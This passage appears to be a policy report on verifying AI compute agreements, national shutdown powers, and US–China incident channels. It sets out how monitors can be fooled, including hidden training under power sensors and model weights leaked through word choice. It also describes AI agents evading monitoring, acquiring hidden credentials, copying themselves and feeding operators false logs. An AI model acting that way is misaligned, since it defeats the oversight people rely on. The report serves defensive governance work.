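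Limits on research could do similar damage. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and making it a serious crime to share it. A co-author of the plan objected that such limits would probably harm the public's ability to judge AI risks. The reader's proposed vetting would also exclude political extremists, and a government could apply that label to its critics. The scientists best able to show that AI was displacing human judgment might then need the government's permission to study it.

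Concentrated power adds to the problem even if officials never misuse data. A government that controls most of the compute in a highly automated economy depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. It can also delay a license for a company or university that opposes it, and each delay could look like ordinary paperwork.

The same records could instead help citizens if some of them were public. Under Plan A, data centers that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. A public register could also show how much of a country's compute each large company and ministry controls, which would help critics see whether power is becoming concentrated. If an agency kept the register secret, only the government would have this information. The register would not need to reveal what any individual asked an AI.

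## Verification designed to reveal less

A public register can show who controls how much compute, but not whether a data center has kept to an agreed limit on training. Inspectors could find out by reading the site's code and data, but they would also learn its owner's secrets. To avoid this trade-off between transparency and security, designers of verification systems want to prove one fact, such as "no training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations took place here in March", and disclose nothing else.

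### Proof without disclosure

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they must confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their protocol borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

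The inspector compares a warhead due for dismantling with one that is surely real, for example because it comes from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each object onto a grid of detectors, and the count at each detector depends on the material in the way. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with the number of neutrons that a real warhead would block. In an invented example, a real warhead lets 700 of 1,000 neutrons through to one detector, so the owner preloads 300. That detector then reads about 1,000, like all the others, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A decoy that lets 900 neutrons through produces a reading of 1,200.

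The owner could try to cheat by preloading only 100 for the decoy. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to each object. A cheating owner has a 50 percent chance of passing one round, but only a 3 percent chance of passing five.

The method works by comparison with a genuine warhead, and there is no equivalent standard for a month of lawful computing. AI inspectors need a record of what the chips did, and a way to question the record without reading it. Andrew Trask and co-authors described the general aim in a 2020 paper on "structured transparency", which means letting information serve an agreed purpose and no other. For a data center, their five requirements would be:

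- **Input privacy:** the inspector gets an answer without seeing the code, data or model weights behind it.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work backward from the answer to those secrets.
- **Input verification:** the answer comes from genuine records.
- **Output verification:** the calculation that produced the answer was correct.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the question, or who receives the answer, without the agreed approval.

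Cryptography and secure hardware can do a lot for privacy and verification. Flow governance depends much more on who holds power.

### One claim about a training run

The most detailed proposal for AI chips is the flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each chip, its memory and a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

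As an illustration, take a site with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. In 30 days the site could perform 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it could break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> per training run. The operator could prove that it had not done so in five steps:

1. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and notes which data and earlier results went into each new result.
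2. It signs a receipt for the result with a private key that never leaves the enclosure. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip, so the processors can trace a finished model back to its random starting point without counting anything twice.
3. The processors add up the receipts. Suppose that 60 percent of the site's capacity went to serving customers and 25 percent to small training runs, the largest of which took 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The chips were idle for 10 percent of the time, and 5 percent of capacity, or 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, is unexplained.
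4. Even if all the unexplained capacity went into the largest run, that run took only 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The processors sign a statement that no run exceeded the limit.
5. The inspector checks the signature and makes sure that the statement covers every registered chip at the site. The inspector learns nothing about the customers, the models or how the site divided its capacity.

Petrie and colleagues call this method compute accounting. It has to cover multiple sites and months, because unexplained capacity adds up. Eight sites like this one would together have just over 10<sup>24</sup> unexplained operations, enough for a forbidden run.

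| Attempt to cheat | What would expose it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Open the enclosure to alter the count | Sensors wipe the signing key, so the chip can issue no more receipts | Early enclosures may not withstand a state's best laboratories |
| Use chips that the statement leaves out | Comparison with the register | Chips that never entered the register |
| Bring in results of unrecorded computing as "training data" | Audits of the data, which the receipts identify by digital fingerprints | Petrie and colleagues consider this an open problem, though probably a solvable one |
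| Split a large model into smaller ones that work together | Many similar runs at the same time | Inspectors have to ask for more information about every run |
| Steal a signing key and forge receipts | Spot checks of the devices | A forged receipt looks exactly like a genuine one |

The processor can only prove claims that someone has defined precisely. It can count operations, but it can't determine whether a user looking for software weaknesses intends to fix or exploit them. When no automatic test exists, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the inspector's representative study the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. This kind of inspection reveals much more than a signed yes or no from the processor.

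Verified records could also make warnings more believable. If a laboratory told a rival country that one of the laboratory's models had tried to deceive its testers, the rival might suspect a trick to slow it down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the laboratory could prove such an incident from its verified records. That would help in both a fast takeover and a crisis between AI powers. A yes-or-no answer is less useful to citizens watching for a gradual loss of control, because it doesn't show a trend. The same records could in principle support public totals, such as the amount of computing each ministry uses, without identifying individual jobs.

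A flexHEG could protect algorithms, weights and customers' data but still reveal a site's location to a rival. Petrie and colleagues expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

### When users cannot afford to refuse

A government could also demand such proofs from its own citizens. *International Security Applications* responds that flexHEGs would "only enable deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". Users would always know what they were proving and could refuse, for example if the demand was illegal. In this respect flexHEGs are better than a secret tap that copies everything.

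But the option to refuse is worth little if the state punishes people for using it. The same paper explains that verification would generally rely on the threat of punishment outside the device, and Petrie and colleagues accept that a government could compel users to provide proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This pressure is useful between rival states, because an agreement that let anyone refuse inspection without consequences would reassure nobody.

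Within a country, the same pressure can expose people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 200 newsrooms rent AI chips, and five use them to analyze leaked cabinet papers. The government orders every newsroom to prove that it has not processed these papers. The other 195 can easily comply, and they have good reason to, because silence would look suspicious. The five can't, so the government identifies them without reading any files, even though every newsroom knew exactly what it was being asked to prove. Without verifiable receipts, the five could have stayed silent or denied processing the papers, and officials would have had to search for evidence.

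The claim about deliberate verification therefore holds against secret monitoring, but not against a state that can ask any question and punish people who refuse to answer. Aarne and Petrie reply that existing technology already makes surveillance easy for a determined state. That is true, but a device that lets users prove their answers are honest also makes it harder for them to refuse to answer. Users need legal limits on what the government may ask, such as a short, fixed list of questions about very large training runs and a court that can strike out any others.

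David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG idea, wanted to build such limits into the chips, with permanent rules about what future rules could require. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in code that nobody could later correct. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people with power over the rules would choose to limit that power.

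A processor that can check a claim can usually also block work that would violate it. Whether it does so depends on its firmware, so anyone who can force an update can turn a device for proving compliance into an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues conclude that devices without forced updates would come closest to the original aims. Owners could then keep firmware with a flaw they can exploit, but inspectors could reject proofs from outdated versions. Those owners could no longer prove compliance, though their chips would keep running.

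The paper also describes voluntary enforcement, in which owners lock their chips to a rule for a fixed period and others can verify the lock. Two rivals could use this to make matching promises that neither could quickly break.

### Six layers of verification

Verification methods outside the chip give the inspector less power over it. For example, a sensor on a power cable cannot stop the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of whose authors work at RAND, sorts verification methods into six layers. It classes flexHEGs as network taps because their guarantee processor reads the data passing between chips.

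| Layer | What it offers | What it can leak | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Detailed logs of the chip's own activity | The logs, if someone breaks the chip's security | Older chips, and chips with a hidden flaw |
| Network taps | A check of declared work against the data that chips exchange | Users' text or model weights, if the tap keeps more than fingerprints | Work whose traffic avoids the tap |
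| Analog sensors, with re-running of sample work | A check of declared work against measurements such as power use | When the site is busy and with what kind of work; re-running also needs the code and data | Hidden work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of any kind of violation, with little new technology | Whatever the employee knows, including unrelated secrets | Projects with a small and loyal staff |
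| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Colleagues, contacts and unrelated projects | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from outside declared sites | Any secret the agency comes across | Whatever the agency fails to find; third parties can hardly check the evidence |

The report predicts that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and that several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, if each of the six layers had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98 percent chance. But each added layer also increases the risk of a leak. If each layer had an independent 5 percent chance of revealing a valuable secret, the chance of at least one leak across all six would be 26 percent. Negotiators who want to protect secrets might therefore prefer two or three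 good layers to all six.

The layers are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because on-chip features, taps and sensors all fail if the forbidden work takes place at an undeclared site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes correctness (known chips do what their owner declared) from completeness (inspectors know about all the relevant chips). It proposes comparing electricity supply with known uses across the national grid, which could limit how much hidden computing a country can run. The method would reveal little about any one company's work, but it would miss sites that generate their own power.

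#### Network taps

A network tap can be designed to reveal very little. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for all data that enters or leaves a data center. The gateway computes hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and sends only these to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks it without showing the data to the inspector. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

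The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the site by watching the line to the inspector through a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fiber that sends part of the light along a second path. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. This prevents either side from using the random numbers to send a hidden message.

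The gateway makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it does not prevent the work itself. Some results could still escape in ordinary answers to customers. Small variations in a chatbot's choice of words can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of a word), even when inspectors re-run the work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Software that always gives exactly the same output for the same input could largely prevent this. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

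Restricting the connections between groups of chips would reveal even less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The outside link could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing the code. However, newer training methods need much less communication between sites, so a limit that works today might fail within a few years.

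#### Power sensors

Several experiments in late 2026 tested what inspectors can learn from electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. That delay would be short enough to help in a fast takeover, whereas re-running samples could take much longer.

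In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the software raised one false alarm. If that rate held for every chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once, but they would then miss small violations. The experiment also used a very small model, and nobody adjusted the hidden training to fool the software.

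The operator can cheat more easily while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, and the software then completely missed one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A power sensor is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on hidden work, as long as the machine has time to spare:

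Most hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty about its energy per operation + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ lowest possible energy per hidden operation

Operators can exploit the uncertainty by running the declared work more efficiently than inspectors can assume and using the saved energy for hidden work. On Nvidia A100 chips, the power readings could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. A schedule designed to evade detection by the power meter hid work equal to at least 41 percent of declared capacity. When inspectors could re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent.

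At the 1,000-chip site in the earlier illustration, an operator hiding 41 percent of capacity could finish a forbidden run within a month, while one hiding 5.9 percent would need more than six months. Re-running work therefore makes power readings far more useful, but the inspectors' facility then needs the operator's code and data, which the sensor alone does not require.

Power readings for a whole data center may still make cheating inefficient. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports simulations by the same team in which the best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. A state with plenty of spare chips might accept the extra computing, but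 it would lose much of the advantage it hoped to gain by cheating.

### Hardware that both sides would trust

Inspectors have to trust the devices that produce the evidence. An American guarantee processor might contain a flaw that lets American intelligence read Chinese secrets, and a Chinese one might sign false receipts. *International Security Applications* cites suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Physical defenses are even harder to check than encryption because engineers have no comparable mathematics for proving them sound.

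The paper considers three ways to build trust. Experts from both blocs could review an existing design, which would be fastest, but they might miss a subtle flaw. They could instead design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could build its own processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could forge a receipt alone. The extra processor might raise the cost of security from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

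However, if a mismatch in the paired design locks the device, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. The blocs could avoid this by having a mismatch invalidate the proof but leave the chip running.

A device with a trusted design can still be compromised during manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and production, and recommends several layers of defense. Aarne and Petrie suggest continuous oversight of the factories, random assignment of devices to buyers, and destructive tests on about one device in a thousand. Testing at that rate has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if there is one.

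How much tampering matters depends on what the device protects. A forbidden training run needs many compromised chips, so inspecting a sample of them is a strong deterrent, but stealing a finished model may take only one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that devices need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, because even a state could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one. This standard makes sense for limits on training but is too weak for protecting model weights, because evidence of a theft does not bring the weights back.

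Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that does not need a jointly trusted processor. Each side supplies its own devices and watches the other's through optical splitters. Both sides still have to trust the physical security of the site and of the facility that re-runs the work, but a building is much easier to inspect than the inside of a chip.

Signatures are another weak point. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends quantum-resistant cryptography, a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. The discoveries that American agencies announced in December 2026 make the choice of cryptography more urgent. Petrie's off-switch design permanently builds elliptic-curve signatures into the chip, and some experts suspect these are affected. If the signatures became forgeable, owners would have to replace the chips.

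### How ready the methods are

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods and grouped them by how close they were to use. Some methods appear in more than one group because some versions are closer to use than others.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registers, customer checks, location checks by software |
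| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEG claims, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed |

The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally among the least mature. Those already in use work best when the operator cooperates or a national regulator has legal power over the operator. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. If chip companies began in January 2027, the methods would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, and the few companies that could build in such features today might no longer dominate the market.

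Devices beside the chip could be ready sooner. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but they have tested the idea only in software so far. Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but the power experiments have now provided some.

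Petrie and colleagues point to a smaller-scale demonstration, a prototype by Trask and others in which a developer and an evaluator test a model without showing each other the model or the test questions. The prototype uses security features that chips already have, but in 2025 those features on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips at once, which a large training run would require. According to HAIGL's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, the Oxford group expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and hoped to support working prototypes later.

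Governments that need an agreement sooner would have to accept more intrusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* argues that physical access can often substitute for immature technology, so inspectors and cameras would do what a guarantee processor might one day do while revealing less. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require owners to switch off AI hardware when the available methods cannot give enough assurance about it, and inspectors would verify that it stayed off. The monitoring body could therefore shut down a country's chips solely because it judged its own tools inadequate.

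## Which investments help in one scenario without harming another

Verification tools that rivals would trust are still years away, but governments can prepare in other ways. Some of these preparations are robust investments, meaning they help in at least one scenario and do no serious harm in the others. Almost any capability can do damage if misused, so governments need a way to compare their options before committing.

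### A test for any investment

A government can ask three questions about a proposed investment:

1. How much would it help or harm in a fast takeover, a gradual loss of control and a multipolar AI conflict?
2. What is the worst that a rival state or an abusive government could do with it?
3. If it proved to be a mistake, could anyone undo it, and how quickly?

A capability usually outlasts the government that built it, so the question about its worst use applies to future officials too. Some investments are much easier to undo than others. Two governments can stop using a telephone line in a day, but nobody can take back a published list of data centers, and a public key built into a million chips stays there until the owners replace the chips.

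The following illustration scores three options. Positive numbers are benefits, negative numbers are harms, and each score allows for likely misuse.

| Illustration | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint shutdown power, with a remote switch | 6 | −1 | −5 | 6 |
| Public declarations of data centers | 2 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| National capacity to stop one's own systems | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

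One way to choose is minimax regret. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available there. In a conflict, the best available score is 1 and the joint shutdown power scores −5, so its regret is 6. The method selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is national capacity. It doesn't require estimates of how likely each scenario is.

The other common method, expected value, multiplies each score by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. If a fast takeover has probability *p* and the other two scenarios are equally likely, the expected values are:

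Joint shutdown power = 6*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 3

National capacity = 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

The ranking depends on how likely people think each scenario is. The joint shutdown power scores best once *p* exceeds four-sevenths, or about 57 percent. If all three scenarios are equally likely, it scores 0 and national capacity scores about 1.7. Someone who puts gradual loss at 70 percent, fast takeover at 20 and conflict at 10 would prefer public declarations, which then score 2.3, compared with 1.4 for national capacity.

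Minimax regret avoids arguments about probability, which helps when several governments have to choose together. But adding a new option can change which of the existing options it favors. Suppose someone proposes a statistical office that tracks human influence and scores 0, 6 and 0. Its largest regret is 6, which is too high for it to be chosen. Yet adding it to the list raises the largest regret of national capacity from 3 to 5, because 6 is now the best score in a gradual loss, and public declarations become the choice instead. A sensible government would notice that it can afford both national capacity and the statistical office.

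Electricity planners face similar choices. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact on the grid* (2026) suggests that they look for "least regrets" solutions across many possible futures instead of relying on a single most likely forecast. It cites the largest public bond failure in US history, which followed an inaccurate forecast of electricity demand. In July 1983, a public power agency in Washington state announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion.

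### Six candidates

The table applies the questions about benefits and reversibility to six investments. Their worst uses need more explanation.

| Investment | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National shutdown capacity | Stops systems within one country | Helps little | Shows rivals that someone can stop a dangerous project | Yes, by repealing the law |
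| Incident channels between governments | Carry warnings across borders | Help little | Let leaders ask whether an attack was deliberate | Yes, at once |
| Shared definitions and exercises | Save time arguing about whether there is an emergency | Make figures comparable across countries and years | Reduce misunderstandings | Mostly, but a new definition interrupts the figures |
| Verification research | Helps a laboratory prove that its warning is genuine | Could support public totals | Makes it possible to check limits | No, because published methods stay known |
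| Protection of model weights | Makes it harder for an AI system or a thief to copy a model | Helps little, and may concentrate power | Keeps stolen models out of a rival's hands | Yes, but nobody can recall a leaked file |
| Resilience of essential services | Keeps hospitals running through an attack or a shutdown | Preserves the skills to work without AI | Leaves an attacker with less to gain | Yes, though the money is gone |

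### National shutdown capacity and the Brown study

A national shutdown capacity consists of the legal powers, technical controls and trained people needed to stop AI systems within one country. Companies have built some of the controls. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The company says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. Such claims are worth testing, since evaluators at METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

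If software controls fail, many people assume that the authorities could simply cut the electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examine this assumption for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. The study arranges the possible responses in six steps, with the most precise first:

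| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection from the network, and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control |
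| Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised |
| Forced disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal authority |
| Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves abroad |

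AI agents in tests have already shown signs of evading monitoring and have acquired credentials without their operators' knowledge. Officials would resort to cutting the power if the developer would not or could not act, if the system had turned the developer's monitoring against the developer, or if nobody could agree in time that control was lost. These failures could easily occur together, because a capable AI system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

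Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot stop the agent, because the license gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate threat, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a civilizational emergency.

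The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to find because running a model takes far less compute than training it, so many small, inconspicuous sites could host it. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

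Federal policy is giving data centers more practice at switching to backup generators. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department now allows grid operators to direct large power users to their own generators during heat waves, and that grid operators count data centers among those users. This leaves more electricity for households, but a site may then also switch smoothly to its generators when officials want it to stop.

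The department issues these orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the section authorizes "temporary" connections of power plants and transmission facilities in a war or emergency. But Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for events inside a computing facility that endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

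Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route if companies do not act voluntarily, and the grid as a weak backstop at best. They also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The invented case suggests some inexpensive improvements. A developer could license a model only to firms that let it stop adapted versions, and a data center could register who can switch off its generators and practice doing so. These measures would not give any foreign state control over the chips.

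Governments can also use new shutdown powers beyond their original purpose. *The President and the Power Grid* describes how the Energy Department used section 202(c) to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan available, although state and federal regulators had decided that the grid did not need it. A government could likewise stretch its power to disconnect data centers, for instance by cutting off one that served its critics. But the best objection to national capacity is that it ends at the border, and copies of the same AI system may still be running abroad.

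### Restrictions short of a full stop

Officials who can only choose between a full stop and doing nothing will often wait too long or do too much. Rasser therefore proposes steps between a patch for a narrow jailbreak and an emergency order. If a model moderately increases the danger of misuse, the agency could allow its release with narrower access and more detailed logs. If users can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could temporarily restrict access and require a fix.

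Restrictions short of a full stop let officials act earlier. For example, if a genuine incident does 1,000 units of harm a day, a full stop might prevent all of it but cause 100 units of harm a day itself, while a restriction might prevent 60 percent of it and cause only 5.

| Illustration: chance that the incident is genuine | Best choice if a full stop is the only tool | Best choice if officials can also restrict |
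|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.8% to 10% | Do nothing | Restrict |
| 10% to 24% | Full stop | Restrict |
| Above 24% | Full stop | Full stop |

When officials can restrict an AI system instead of shutting it down, they act on much weaker evidence but order a full stop less often. This reduces false shutdowns and lets them respond to incidents that would otherwise go unanswered. It works less well against a system that notices the restriction and uses the time to hide copies of itself.

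Under Rasser's plan, the government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Skeptics doubt that anyone can review an advanced model in the 72 hours the plan allows for emergencies. Rasser replies that the agency would only check a specific claim, using results from a 30-day review before the model's release. That requires a capable agency. Rasser would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US testing body, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year.

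### Incident channels between governments

An incident channel lets one government warn another about an AI system, or ask about an event that looks like an attack. The most important example is the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, though much of it was still undecided that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both official texts. The American text refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", although *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to use Trump's name.

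Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, described the channel as still a concept. The governments had not agreed who would decide that an incident seriously threatened national security, or whether one side alone could set the threshold for reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, but China had not clearly named anyone to take the calls. Officials planned to continue the broader AI dialogue in Shenzhen in November.

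Huxiu also relays a CNN report about a near miss that spring. An American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu suspects the story prompted the agreement, because talks took place two days after CNN published it. The timing alone is weak evidence, and neither government has linked the two. But the incident shows that a channel could be useful even when no AI system has escaped, because officials could have used it to ask about the ship before boarding it.

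The best objection is that governments can lie over a channel. A state that launches a cyberattack could blame a runaway AI system to delay retaliation, or could invent an escape to make its rival pause valuable work. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that an attack came from a runaway system and a 70 percent chance that the rival ordered it, and the rival then says it has lost control of an AI system. If a government that had lost control would send this message 90 percent of the time, and one that had ordered the attack would send it 60 percent of the time, the analysts should raise their estimate of a runaway system only to 39 percent. If the message comes with evidence that a government could supply 60 percent of the time after a real loss of control but could fake only 5 percent of the time, they should raise it to 84 percent.

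A channel is therefore much more useful when governments have other ways to check what they hear. Regular contact also helps, because officials learn how their counterparts normally behave. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before their first AI crisis. Their organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing escalation. Such a system would matter in a takeover like the one in RAND's exercise, where players expected the AI agents to have compromised ordinary networks.

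### Shared definitions and exercises

People using an incident channel need to agree on what counts as an incident. Huxiu cites a Stanford report that counted 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, and a British organization, CLTR, that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI loss of control by August 2026. The periods differ, but the apparently narrower category has the much larger count, so the two organizations are evidently counting different things.

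Definitions of loss of control differ too. Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition, under which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system adequately, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the operator must be unable to prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. If AI agents broke into another company and their developer then stopped them, the event might meet RAND's definition but not the institute's. Two governments that used different definitions could disagree in good faith about whether they owed each other a warning.

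The institute proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning, in which analysts agree beforehand on signs of a coming danger and watch for them. Exercises can then test whether officials recognize the signs and know whom to call. These exercises can use invented countries and systems, so nobody has to disclose real defenses.

Defining incidents, reporting them and running exercises gives nobody control over another state's chips, which makes this work one of the safest investments. However, a state that knows the reporting threshold can keep its incidents just below it, and an exercise may teach a rival how its opponents make decisions. The best objection comes from people who worry about a gradual loss of control. Definitions written for sudden escapes don't cover a ministry that has stopped reading its own advice, and a low count of escapes may reassure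 people and distract them from that change.

### Where rivals can cooperate on technical safety

Rival states could cooperate on several kinds of technical work, including shared definitions. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | What makes cooperation safer | What could go wrong |
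|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm claims about AI and mostly do not improve it | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses, or a partner plants a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | They record what all the parties already know | States write standards that favor their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software for testing or a joint computing cluster | Each partner can see much of what the others do with it | A partner misuses the computing power or tampers with the system |
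| Evaluations of AI models | Tests for false or biased answers need few secrets | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities help a rival, and tests of cyber skills reveal weaknesses |

They judge verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation and the other two more difficult, but do not rule them out. The study does not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so an easy area may not be the most useful one. Some cooperation already exists. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. The 2024 interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety brought together experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China.

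In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The United States and China could similarly share methods for stopping their own AI systems. Each would be safer from the other's accidents without gaining the ability to shut down the other's systems.

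#### Verification research

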